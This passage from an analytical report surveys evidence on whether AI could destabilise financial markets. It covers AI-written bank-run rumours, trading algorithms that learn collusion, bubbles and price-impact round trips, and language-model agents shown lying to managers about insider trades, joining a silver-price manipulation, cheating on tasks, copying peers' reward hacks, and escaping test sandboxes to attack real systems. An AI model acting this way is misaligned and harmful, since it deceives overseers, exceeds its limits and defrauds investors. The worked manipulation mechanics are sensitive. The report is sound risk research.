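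On this evidence, the essay does not count as information-based manipulation, because it was openly hypothetical. That also made it hard to rebut. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a detailed reply within days, but nobody could check in February 2026 what the economy would look like in 2028. The size of the fall doesn't show whether anyone bet on the essay's effect before it appeared.

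### What people say they would do

In February 2025, the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a study of AI-written rumours about British banks. They showed examples to 500 people in the UK and asked whether they would move their money. The trade publication Tech Monitor reported that 33.6% said they were extremely likely to and another 27.2% said somewhat likely. The study also estimated that every £10 spent on social media adverts could move as much as £1 million of deposits (Cyprus Mail, *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows*, 2025).

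The researchers projected withdrawals from survey answers and did not observe any. They estimated that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to move an average balance of £8,267 each, or £3.3 million in total. That is about two thirds of the 608 people in every 1,000 who would have said they were extremely or somewhat likely to move their money. The projection assumes that most of these people would do what they told a pollster, and that someone scrolling past an advert would give it as much attention as someone taking a survey. At a rate of £1 million for every £10 spent on adverts, an advertiser could move £1 billion for £10,000.

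Moving money takes more effort than saying one is "extremely likely" to do it, and it usually requires an account at another bank. A real customer might also see the bank's denial, or remember that UK deposit insurance at the time covered £85,000, about ten times the average balance in the study. Neither press account mentions a comparison group, which would show how many people were already thinking of switching banks.

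The Metro Bank rumour is rough evidence against the idea that 40% of people who see such a claim withdraw their savings. The bank had 1.7 million customers, according to Which?'s *Metro Bank share price plummets* (2019), and photographs showed tens of them queuing. We don't know how many had seen the rumour or how many moved money online.

The survey could also underestimate the danger, because respondents answered questions about a message, not about a queue outside their branch or news that their neighbours had already left the bank. The study is decent evidence that people find AI-written rumours believable, but it provides little evidence of how many would act on them.

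Real bank runs provide evidence about how people behave, but it is hard to separate the effects of rumour from those of fact. *Narrative Integrity Risk* (Beall, Blask and Reynolds, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, that banks with more social media discussion before a run suffered steeper share price falls. But people talk more about a bank that is in trouble, and Silicon Valley Bank's losses were real. Beall and colleagues also write that AI-enabled coordinated market manipulation is "already well underway". The AI cases they describe, however, are frauds, such as a deepfake video call that cost the engineering firm Arup more than £20 million. These cases show that AI can trick people into handing over money, but they don't show that anyone has used it to move a market.

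### How well AI persuades

Experiments on persuasion come closer to measuring what AI can make people do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), volunteers discussed political issues by text with either an AI or a human. The AI shifted their opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and talking to a professional fundraiser by about 7p.

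They also found that the AI persuaded people largely by making many factual claims, and that false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were poor at noticing when their partner had made things up. The effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but that would be too late to help a bank, since a run can be over in two days.

However, when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were paid volunteers. A rumour on WhatsApp is a few lines long, so these results don't show whether an AI would write a better one than a person.

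In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for their own purposes. For some of them, it spent eight weeks quietly arguing against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by the equivalent of about one percentage point, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

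The covert chatbot had few chances to argue its position on basic income, because after five weeks only a third of its users had seen any mention of the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations, but 40% of users still never encountered it.

This is reassuring about a slow campaign to undermine trust in a bank that nobody is thinking about, but less so about a bank already in the news, because worried customers would raise the subject themselves. If someone had tampered with a popular chatbot so that it cast doubt on the bank, their conversations with it would be closer to the one that moved opinion by 21 points. Neither experiment tested whether people would then move their savings, and a donation from a £1 bonus is a poor guide to that.

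## Whether trading algorithms learn to destabilise markets

A trading program trained only to make money might push prices down without anyone intending it. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised this possibility in 2025 without citing an experiment, but several researchers have run relevant experiments.

Yang's programs could choose "attack" as an action. In a harder test, a program can make only ordinary purchases and sales, and researchers check whether it ends up moving prices to profit from the change.

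### Early experiments

In 2016 Enrique Martínez-Miranda and two co-authors used reinforcement learning to study unfair trading. According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, the researchers defined the honest and dishonest actions themselves. The dishonest ones included spoofing, which means placing orders and cancelling them before they trade to mislead others about demand, and pinging, which means sending small orders to find out whether a large hidden one is waiting. The program learned when each action paid, given the trading costs, penalties and market liquidity, but it did not have to invent a way to cheat.

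In 2020, Takanobu Mizuta ran a genetic algorithm in an artificial market that included traders who followed trends. The algorithm tried out many strategies, kept the most profitable, and combined and altered them to make new ones. It found a pump-and-dump pattern, in which a trader buys to drive the price up and sells once others have followed.

That result depends on the trend followers. They are positive-feedback traders, and a manipulator can make money when such traders extend a price move, as the earlier examples showed. Mizuta's algorithm arrived at this strategy by trial and selection. If trend followers sell after a fall as readily as they buy after a rise, the same strategy works with a short position and a falling price.

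### Colluding without an agreement

A single large trader can rarely move a big market, so it matters whether several programs can learn to act together. The best-known evidence is about programs that learn to trade less, which is almost the opposite of causing a crash.

Suppose two speculators know that a share priced at £10 is really worth £12. Every million shares bought raises the price by £1, and both pay the final price. If they compete, each buys about 667,000 shares, the price rises to £11.33 and each gains about £444,000. If each buys only 500,000, the price rises only to £11 and each gains £500,000.

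Either speculator could earn more in a single round by cheating. If one buys 750,000 shares while the other buys 500,000, the cheat gains £562,500 and the other gains only £375,000. But the price rises to £11.25 instead of £11, which reveals the cheating. If the other speculator responds by competing hard in later rounds, the cheat, having gained an extra £62,500 once, earns about £56,000 less per round than it would have by cooperating, and is worse off overall after two such rounds. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, because a price outside the expected range triggers the punishment.

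Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether Q-learning programs would hold back in this way. Their simulated market had several programs with private information about an asset's value. It also had noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to value, a large investor who ignored news about value, and a market maker that learned from past orders how to set prices. Each program could see the last round's price but not the other programs' orders, and the programs could not exchange messages.

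In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) reports that the algorithms still earned more than competing traders would when noise traders had either little effect on prices or a large one, but not when the effect was moderate.

When there was little noise trading, the programs learned price-trigger strategies, in which they punished each other if the price suggested that one of them had cheated. A price of £11.25 is good evidence of cheating if nothing else could have caused it. But if noise traders often move the price by 50p, it is hardly evidence at all, and the punishment stops working.

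With a lot of noise, the programs also held back, but because of a bias in how they learned. A program that traded heavily and happened to lose money lowered its estimate of heavy trading's value and seldom tried it again. This is much like the hot stove effect that made Q-learning investors leave a fund too readily. All the programs had the same bias, so they all traded too little and profited from the lack of competition. Goldstein calls the low-noise result "artificial intelligence" and the high-noise result "artificial stupidity".

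The distinction affects how long collusion would last. A firm with a better learning method could exploit rivals that were trading too little by mistake. Dou and colleagues write that this form of collusion is more likely when speculators use similar algorithms and none seeks an advantage from a better one. Collusion through a price-trigger strategy is more durable because the strategy already includes a response to a rival who trades more.

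Both forms of collusion make the market less liquid and its prices less informative, so an outside shock or an attacker's order would probably move prices further. Neither form causes market stress by itself. The result also shows that programs can coordinate through a shared price alone.

### Building a bubble together

The programs in the collusion study use what Goldstein calls reactive Q-learning, which responds only to the results of past actions. Creating a bubble is hard to learn this way because the early trades don't look profitable. They make money only if other traders react and the speculator waits for them to do so.

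Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, presents work with Goldstein and Ji on programs that also plan. Planning here means anticipating how a trade made now will change the situation in which the program trades later. Their market has three main groups:

- A few informed speculators, each large enough to affect the price.
- Positive-feedback investors, like the trend followers in Mizuta's market.
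- Arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but cannot do so without limit.

The researchers first worked out in theory when speculators could profit by creating a bubble together, then replaced the speculators with learning programs. The programs learned to trade heavily in the same direction until the price was far from the asset's value, and then to unwind their positions together. Their profit came from the feedback investors. A bubble can also be negative, with the price falling below the asset's value before it recovers.

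Goldstein describes one such path. When the asset's true value rises, the programs buy until the price exceeds the new value, then sell until the price falls back to it. Neither reactive Q-learning nor traders who simply competed produced this pattern.

An example with two speculators shows why the pattern is hard to sustain. Suppose again that every million shares sold lowers the price by £1. The speculators each sell 500,000 shares short at an average of £9.50, and the price falls from £10 to £9. Feedback investors, who react to a fall of £1 or more, sell another million shares, and the price drops to £8. The arbitrageurs have run out of money. The speculators then buy back their shares together at an average of £8.50 and make £500,000 each.

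When the price is at the bottom, each speculator would prefer to buy first. The first to buy pays £8.25 on average and makes £625,000, leaving £375,000 for the other. Dou calls this time inconsistency, because a plan that suited both speculators at the start no longer does once the bubble has formed.

The strategy can also fail at the beginning, if one speculator doesn't sell. The price then falls only to £9.50, the feedback investors do nothing, and the other speculator buys back without a profit. It can't easily punish the one that held back, because without a bubble there is little profit to take away. In the collusion study, by contrast, a speculator could punish a cheat in any round just by trading more.

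The programs overcame both problems without communicating. They learned "compounded price-trigger rules" (the abstract's term), a more elaborate form of the strategy that supported collusion. When feedback trading was strong, they settled on destabilising behaviour. This learned behaviour fits the weak sense of "deliberate", since the programs cause instability where it is profitable.

This is the closest experimental support for the Bank of England's 2025 warning. It also fits Hall's imaginary trader, Flo, which amplifies outside shocks. In Goldstein's example, a real change in value starts the move, not the programs. A market might therefore look normal until news arrived, then overreact to it.

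A crash can come at the start or the end of the process. In a negative bubble, the speculators create the opportunity by driving the price down. In an ordinary bubble, they profit as the price rises, and it falls when they sell. Goldstein (2026) calls this second kind of fall a "crash-like reversal" in slides for the forum. A regulator that watched only for large short positions would miss this kind of crash, because the speculators own the asset until the price starts to fall.

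The set-up helps the programs because it has only a few speculators, the researchers built in planning, and the feedback investors have enough money to make a bubble worthwhile. Real markets contain such investors, including leveraged funds that have to sell after a fall, as happened in the 2022 gilt crisis. But those funds sell because they have reached a limit, and most of the time they are far from it.

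Volatile prices alone would not show that a program had learned to manipulate the market. Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025) model a market with rational investors and a Q-learning trader whose demand depends on how well its past trades turned out. Good returns make it buy more, which affects the next returns, and this feedback makes prices more volatile without any manipulation. When the other investors have strong reasons to trade risks with each other, the trader can even leave investors better off on average.

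### One program and a round trip

Tsaknaki and colleagues ran a simpler experiment without the other speculators and the trend followers. They placed one program in a market designed so that a trader could profit from price impact alone. The program had 21 steps to buy and sell, and had to start and finish with no holding, so it could not profit simply by owning an asset that happened to rise.

Each trade in this market has two effects. If v is the number of units traded,

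- the lasting change in the price is θ × v^δ, with θ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.1;
- the temporary change, which affects only the price of that trade, is κ × v, with κ = 0.0003.

Buying raises the price and selling lowers it. Because δ is so small, an order ten times as large moves the later price only 26% further. As in the earlier square-root example, a trader can exploit this by placing many small orders in one direction and a few large ones in the other.

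The best plan that uses only two order sizes buys 0.184 units a step for 18 steps and sells 1.10 units a step for the last three. The profit comes about as follows:

1. Each purchase raises the price by about 0.000084, so all 18 raise it by 0.00152.
2. The average purchase costs 0.00077 more than the starting price, including the temporary effect.
3. Each sale lowers the price by only about 0.00010, although it is six times as large as a purchase.
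4. The average sale brings in 0.00109 more than the starting price, after the temporary effect.
5. The plan earns about 0.000315 a unit on 3.3 units, or 0.00104 in all.

Buying for 17 steps earns almost the same as buying for 18, while buying for 19 earns about 0.00088. A numerical search that let every trade be a different size found a plan that earned roughly twice as much as the two-size plan in the tests.

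The plan also works in reverse. A trader who sells 0.184 units a step for 18 steps and then buys back in three large orders expects the same profit and leaves the price about 0.0012 lower. Each repetition would lower the price further, although the trader would finish every round with no position.

The assumed impact law strongly favours a manipulator. If δ were 0.5 and the other numbers stayed the same, the best two-size plan would earn about 0.00006, roughly a twentieth of what it earns under the assumed law. With proportional impact (δ = 1), it would earn nothing.

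### What the program learned

Tsaknaki and colleagues tested whether a program could find a profitable round trip without being given the impact law. They used a form of reinforcement learning with two neural networks, one that chooses the size of each trade and another that estimates how good the choice is. The program's only inputs were its current holding, the time and the price. It was trained on 500 simulated round trips.

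For comparison, the researchers built a trader that was given the form of the law but not the values of θ, δ and κ. It estimated these values from either 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, then used its estimates to calculate the best plan. They tested every method on 1,000 new round trips at each of three levels of volatility and repeated the estimation 100 times.

| Random price movement per step | Two-size plan, true values known | Estimates from 500 orders | Estimates from 5,000 orders | Reinforcement learning, 500 round trips |
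|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0013 | −0.1071 | 0.0013 | 0.0005 |
| 0.003 | 0.0014 | −0.2562 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| 0.0168 | 0.0032 | −0.5942 | −0.4082 | 0.0011 |

The figures are average profits per round trip. At the middle level of volatility, reinforcement learning made a small but statistically significant profit. The trader with 5,000 orders to learn from roughly broke even, and the one with 500 lost far more than the best two-size plan could gain. The 500-order trader's estimates were so noisy that a losing plan could look profitable. For example, at the middle level of volatility, the reported estimate of δ was 0.79, with a standard error of 0.94, when the true value was 0.1.

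At the lowest volatility, the estimating trader beat reinforcement learning only when given ten times as much data. With 500 examples each, reinforcement learning did better at that volatility too.

No method made a statistically significant profit at the highest volatility, which the researchers based on the movement of Microsoft's shares in April 2018. The two-size plan still has an expected profit of 0.00104 at that level, because random price movements average out to zero. But the result of a single round trip typically varies by about 0.144, almost 140 times as much. A trader would need some 77,000 round trips to be reasonably sure that the plan made money, compared with about 2,400 at the middle level and 1,100 at the lowest. After 1,000 round trips at the highest volatility, the trader would have about a 40% chance of having lost money.

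The program may have discovered less for itself than its profits suggest. It learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last one, but the rules required it to finish with no holding. It bought first because its reward, as stated in the paper, counted the value of each purchase as a gain, although a real buyer pays out cash. When the researchers changed the reward so that sales counted as gains instead, the program sold first.

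The program learned to keep its trades small. It could trade up to 15 units a step, but by the two-size formula, buying equal amounts for 20 steps and then selling once is profitable only if each purchase is below about 0.14 units. Such a plan can earn at most about 0.0005, close to what the program made at the two lower levels of volatility. That is an impressive result from 500 attempts, but the researchers had supplied much of the strategy's outline.

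The reversed version is more worrying for market stress because its reward, which resembles the cash a trader receives, led the program to sell short first. A system that weights money now above money later may favour short selling for that reason alone.

Even so, the experiment is more about manipulation than instability. The two-size plan raises the price by at most 0.00152, while random movements at the highest volatility typically come to about 0.077 over 21 steps, some 50 times as much. Nobody watching the price would notice the plan, and nothing in the simulated market could turn its small push into a fire sale. The programs that built bubbles together are better evidence of that danger, because other traders amplified their actions.

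### What the simulations leave out

Goldstein argues that experiments on AI traders are easier to apply to the real world than experiments on people. A volunteer may behave differently in a laboratory, whereas a trading algorithm has no information about whether its market is simulated. That is a fair point about the algorithm, but the simulated market may differ from a real one, and an algorithm can learn only from the market it trades in.

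One difference between the round-trip experiment and real markets is surveillance. Martínez-Miranda and co-authors included penalties, but the program in the round-trip experiment faced none for manipulating the price. If a round trip earned 0.001 and had a 1% chance of leading to a fine, any fine above 0.1 would make it unprofitable on average. A program could learn this only if the fine were subtracted from its reward, and real fines often arrive years after the trade. India's regulator, for instance, issued its order against Jane Street almost 18 months after the trading day it examined most closely.

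A real trader can also run out of money. At high volatility, the two-size plan has a positive expected profit but a good chance of losing money for a long time, and a firm would probably shut down a program with that record well before 77,000 round trips. Speculators who build a bubble face a larger version of the same problem, because they must hold their positions while the price moves further from the asset's value, and unexpected news could ruin them before they unwind.

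Rivals would change their behaviour too. A real trend follower who lost money in repeated bubbles would eventually change strategy or go out of business, and the profit from exploiting them would disappear. Other firms might recognise the pattern and buy before the bottom, as competing predatory traders do in a fire sale. But new victims do arrive, and funds that must sell to meet a margin call cannot choose to stop selling.

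Other learning programs can make it harder for a trading program to learn, even when they aren't trying to compete with it. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, trained AI traders in a simulated market with realistic price impact. The traders behaved broadly as a fully informed trader would, but fell short of that standard when many of them interacted. Each one has to experiment to learn, and its experiments add noise to the prices the others learn from. The programs that colluded or built bubbles had far fewer rivals than a trader in a large market would.

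Practising on a live market would also cost money. In the round-trip experiment, a single trade at the 15-unit limit costs 0.0675 in temporary price impact, about 65 times the expected profit of the best two-size plan. A program can make such mistakes in a simulator without losing real money, but on a live market its owner would see the losses.

Firms therefore have good reason to train trading programs on recorded prices or in simulators. Only a simulator can teach a program that its own trades move the market, and what the program learns is no more accurate than the simulator's impact law. If that law is wrong, a program might learn a manipulation that works only in the simulator and then try it in real markets. It would probably lose money, but its trades would move real prices until someone stopped it.

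Researchers can't yet tell from trading records how often any of this happens because, as Goldstein notes, they don't have data on which firms use which algorithms. Evidence of collusion is firmer outside finance. Dou and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Assad and co-authors as evidence that sellers' use of pricing algorithms can lead to collusion and higher prices. Sellers can repeatedly change a price and watch how a competitor responds, at little cost. A program learning to start a crash would get far fewer chances to practise, and each would be expensive.

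## What language-model agents do when rules stand between them and profit

A language model's training text includes accounts of bear raids and of the laws against them, so it could plan a manipulation in words before placing an order, whereas a Q-learning program has to discover a profitable crash by trial and error. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether a language model would break a rule that it can quote.

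### The insider tip

In the 2023 paper *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, Jérémy Scheurer and two colleagues at Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of a simulated share portfolio. The agent's manager wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed a much better quarter, and the agent's first searches for good trades failed. Then a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The messages made clear that management disapproved of trading on such tips, and no instruction told GPT-4 to lie.

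GPT-4 bought the shares in roughly three quarters of the runs. In about nine out of ten of those, it gave the manager a false reason for the trade, and it usually repeated the falsehood when the manager asked directly. It traded on the tip less often when the pressure was lower or the risk of being caught was higher. Shkolnikov (2026) notes in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the rate also changed substantially as the instructions went from permissive to strongly discouraging.

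Shkolnikov argues that the experiment supplied both the role and the motive, so it can't show that GPT-4 had a deceptive aim of its own. Shkolnikov rebuilt part of the scenario for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, two 2026 models that anyone can download. The agent had already traded on the tip and was asked whether it had received inside information. Both models were more inclined to lie when the manager didn't already know about the tip, so that the lie could work. Their preference for concealing it was stronger by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. But the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question, and it shrank to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen when the wording was negative.

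Shkolnikov also gave the models a motive to conceal the tip, since disclosing it would forfeit the profit. Adding an explicit instruction to credit the trade to public analysis raised concealment by another 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The lower rates without that instruction offer little reassurance about misuse, where a person can supply both the motive and the lie, but they are more relevant to an agent that would have to think of the deception itself.

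DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tried 149 variations of the insider-trading prompt on a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. The model refused most of them and traded in a minority. None of these follow-ups used one of the most capable models of 2026. The scenario is also becoming less useful as a test, because it has been public since 2023 and researchers keep reusing it. *When Agents Collude* (2026), for example, uses the same invented firm and share. A newer model may have read about the test in training, in which case a refusal would be weak evidence of how it would respond to an unfamiliar temptation.

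### A request to push down the price of silver

*A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026) tested whether an agent would help cause a price move, rather than exploit one that was coming anyway, as insider trading does. The agent was Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model from 2025, acting as a bank's silver trader. The other traders' messages came from real chats quoted in a lawsuit over silver prices.

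The agent could take a short position, and its trades moved the simulated price. It could also see its clients' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a set level. Pushing the price down to that level would cause forced sales, like a small fire sale. In each run, a trader at another bank asked six times for help moving the price, and Margolin varied how the trader phrased the request.

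| What the other trader stressed | Agent went along | Agent went along when a second bank joined in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral wording) | 5% | 3% |
| A shared loss to avoid | 25% | 28% |
| A shared gain to make | 10% | 12% |
| A loss that would be the agent's fault | 33% | 48% |
| A gain that would be to the agent's credit | 18% | 40% |

Each figure is based on 60 requests across ten runs. The difference between 5% and 33% is too large to be chance, but the difference between 33% and 48% might be. "Went along" means the agent traded in the direction requested, which doesn't prove that it meant to manipulate the price. In some cases, though, its written reasoning leaves little doubt that it did. One agent planned a sale to "exacerbate the downward pressure and potentially trigger the stop-loss".

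Clients lost $0.76 million on the triggered orders over the ten runs with neutral wording and $2.81 million with blaming wording. Margolin mostly found a small model giving in to a persuasive colleague. Joining the scheme in the first month, when most of the cooperation happened, made the agent no more money than refusing. Messages from its management about a recent loss or profit, and what another would mean for the desk, led it to trade 10 to 19 times as much but did not make it more willing to join.

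The model's judgment of whether a request was market manipulation didn't predict whether it would trade. When Margolin stopped the simulation and asked, the model gave "yes" an average probability of 27% under neutral wording and 12% to 15% under the other wordings. Whether it raised the subject unprompted was a better predictor. The agent's reasoning mentioned manipulation or illegality in 52 of the 245 cases where it declined and in none of the 55 where it complied.

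A second small model, Ministral 3 14B, complied with 27% of the neutral requests, and the other wordings made no clear difference, so the effect of blame may be specific to Gemma. Margolin also ran a control without any requests. On 30 occasions, Gemma never made the trade that the other bank would have requested. This is the experiment's closest test of whether an agent starts a manipulation by itself, but it is small. Even if the occasions were independent, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing no such trades if the true rate were 10%.

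In an earlier simulation, described in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), a trading program trained by reinforcement learning controlled what a language model posted on a simulated social network. The program learned to use false posts to mislead another trader that followed their sentiment. This raised the program's profit by about 50%, according to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026). Nobody had instructed the program to carry out this information-based manipulation. But the strategy came from the program's training on profit, while the language model only wrote the messages, and the other trader was designed to rely on the posts.

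### Broken rules in ordinary trading

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, break market rules even when nobody tempts them to, though it often looks like carelessness. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave several models $100,000 each to trade for ten simulated days under rules such as a daily limit on price changes or a ban on short selling. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke a rule in 8.0% of its orders, Anthropic's Claude Fable in 11.5% and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 11.8%.

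Pressure for profit and appetite for risk both seemed to increase rejected orders. All three models had more orders rejected when the instructions asked for maximum profit than when they asked for good returns within the rules. GPT-6 Astra's rejection rate was 14.6% with an aggressive persona and 3.2% with a conservative one, while Kimi K3's rates were 28.8% and 9.0%. These figures include orders that failed for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of cash. Also asking the models to avoid detection had no consistent effect.

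A model that was breaking rules strategically would have responded to that last instruction and avoided orders that the simulator was bound to reject. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro, an older model, wrote that a share had risen 15.4%, beyond the 10% daily limit. It then tried to sell at that price and wrote that the order complied with all the rules. None of the models could manipulate this market, because their trades didn't affect prices.

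*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested two Claude 5.5 models in a simulated market where orders could affect prices. When the models were given legitimate trading tasks, the only kind of suspicious conduct it found was a model trading with itself. One of the two models refused all 240 requests to devise a manipulation.

Other models are much more compliant. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a test of 16 models told to protect a company's profits in a scenario that involved covering up fraud and violence. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the runs, and seven did so systematically. Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT 5.2 resisted. Someone planning misuse can choose the model, so the risk depends more on the most compliant model than on the average.

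### Cheating when the prize is a finished task

Far more evidence exists on cheating outside finance. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the program that scores them or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was using. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered 20 models on 25 such scenarios. Faisal reports that cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

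AI agents cheat at different rates, and the developer's choices evidently make a large difference. If the lowest rate carried over to real work, a firm that gave its agents 1,000 tasks a day would still see about eight cases of cheating a day.

Instructions help, as they did with the insider tip. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on hacking exercises. The sternest warning cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. Concealment also persists in newer models. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on similar tasks in July 2026, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

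Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

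Vaid's agents could read each other's work, as agents inside one trading firm might. Rival firms' agents usually see only prices and orders, so bad habits would spread less easily between firms. The silver experiment suggests that a shared chatroom could be enough to spread them.

### Unplanned attacks on real systems

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents adapted their plans over a long period and left messages for each other. Shkolnikov accepts this as strong evidence that the agents were capable and poorly controlled, but points out that the test had set their goal and that the surrounding software kept calling the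 models until a preset stopping point.

Several Claude models also attacked real systems during hacking exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic called the actions misaligned but narrow, because the models never strayed from the exercise, in some cases tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done. In October it reported further unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most of those cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

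In all these incidents the agent went too far while pursuing a goal somebody had given it. Anthropic has also published case studies in which models act on their own motivations against a user's instructions. Its examples include protecting another model and steering a human colleague, but none involves acquiring money.

### Joining a bubble knowingly

An agent can worsen market stress without breaking any rule. Researchers use simulated asset markets to test whether language models trade on an asset's value or on predictions of what other traders will do. In a reassuring early result, *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found that language models did not reliably produce the large bubbles that human volunteers do.

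Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models and got more varied results. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 rounds, and their forecasts set the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05.

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the asset's true value. Agents earn points for accurate forecasts and nothing if they miss by more than 7.

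Suppose five agents always forecast 120 and the sixth, which knows the true value is 60, forecasts 60. The price is about 108, so the sixth agent earns nothing. If it instead joins the bubble by forecasting 117, the price rises by about 9, to about 116.7, and the agent earns almost the maximum.

Some advanced models settled on the asset's true value when trading with each other, but switched to following the trend when other agents did. Saxena and colleagues found that this switch could raise the models' profits and make prices more volatile. Gemini 3 Flash appeared to reason about what the other agents were thinking. In mixed markets, the same set-up could produce a stable price in one run and repeated bubbles in the next.

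In *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), agents traded shares whose true value they could calculate from the dividends. During bubbles, agents wrote in their private notes that they were chasing momentum or riding the bubble. Such notes can be rationalisations, but one reason to take these seriously is that prompts encouraging or discouraging particular habits changed the size of the bubbles.

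These agents resemble the positive-feedback traders that a manipulator needs, except that some of them know the price is wrong. They are less like the manipulator, because no agent in either market could have profited by betting on a crash. Ouyang and Sui banned short selling, and Saxena and colleagues' agents only made forecasts.

### From a broken rule to a planned crisis

No language-model agent is known to have caused market stress, or tried to, in order to gain resources. Predicting that one will means extrapolating from agents that cheat on tasks, hide a tip or help a colleague move a price.

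One argument for extrapolating to higher-stakes settings is that bad habits generalise. This is the claim in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. It has some experimental support from an August 2026 study by Anthropic, in which, InternetUA reports, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

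The tests could also understate the risk if models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Some recent models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. In more than 120,000 replies, Margolin's Gemma showed no sign of recognising the famous lawsuit it was re-enacting, but a stronger model might well have recognised it.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. If it believes nobody can be hurt, it may do things in a simulation that it would refuse to do in a real situation, and then the test overstates the danger. Such a belief may help explain Claude's attacks on real systems, but it can't be the whole explanation. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged the greater risk of harm and still took offensive actions.

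The other reason to discount the results is that the pressure was contrived. Scheurer and his colleagues combined a failing firm, a fruitless search and a perfectly timed tip. Luo and colleagues put two 15% price jumps into ten days to make sure their agents ran into the rules. Few real trading days are like that. But traders do work for managers who threaten to close their desks, and the messages in the silver experiment are based on real ones.

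The larger gap is between what agents have been seen to do and what causing a crisis for resources would require. An agent would have to want something beyond its current task, keep wanting it for days or weeks, and hide a large position from its owner and its broker. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combine overreach with deception. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection, but no agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.

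That gap is much smaller for an agent whose task is to make money. An agent told to earn as much as possible by Friday doesn't need a goal of its own, and the overreach that led other agents to break into a company for test answers could lead it to deliberately move a price. Of the simulated markets in which researchers have placed language models, only Margolin's combined short positions, price impact and forced sales by others, and in that simulation another bank suggested the scheme. Nobody has yet published the same experiment with a frontier model that has a profit target and receives no such suggestion.

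## What an attack requires and whether an AI would choose it

An AI agent willing to cause a crash would need more than a plan. Like any attacker, it would need starting money, an account in the name of a legal person (a human or a company), a position taken in advance, a trigger, good timing, and a way to keep the profits if investigated. How hard these are to get depends on the attacker.

| Requirement | A person directing an AI | A trading system inside a large fund | An agent acting alone |
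|---|---|---|---|
| Starting capital | The person's own or borrowed money | The fund's money, up to its limits | Nothing until it earns or steals some |
| Account | In the person's or a company's name | In the fund's name | A crypto wallet, or somebody else's account |
| Position in advance | Whatever a broker will allow | Whatever the risk managers will allow | Small, and mostly in crypto |
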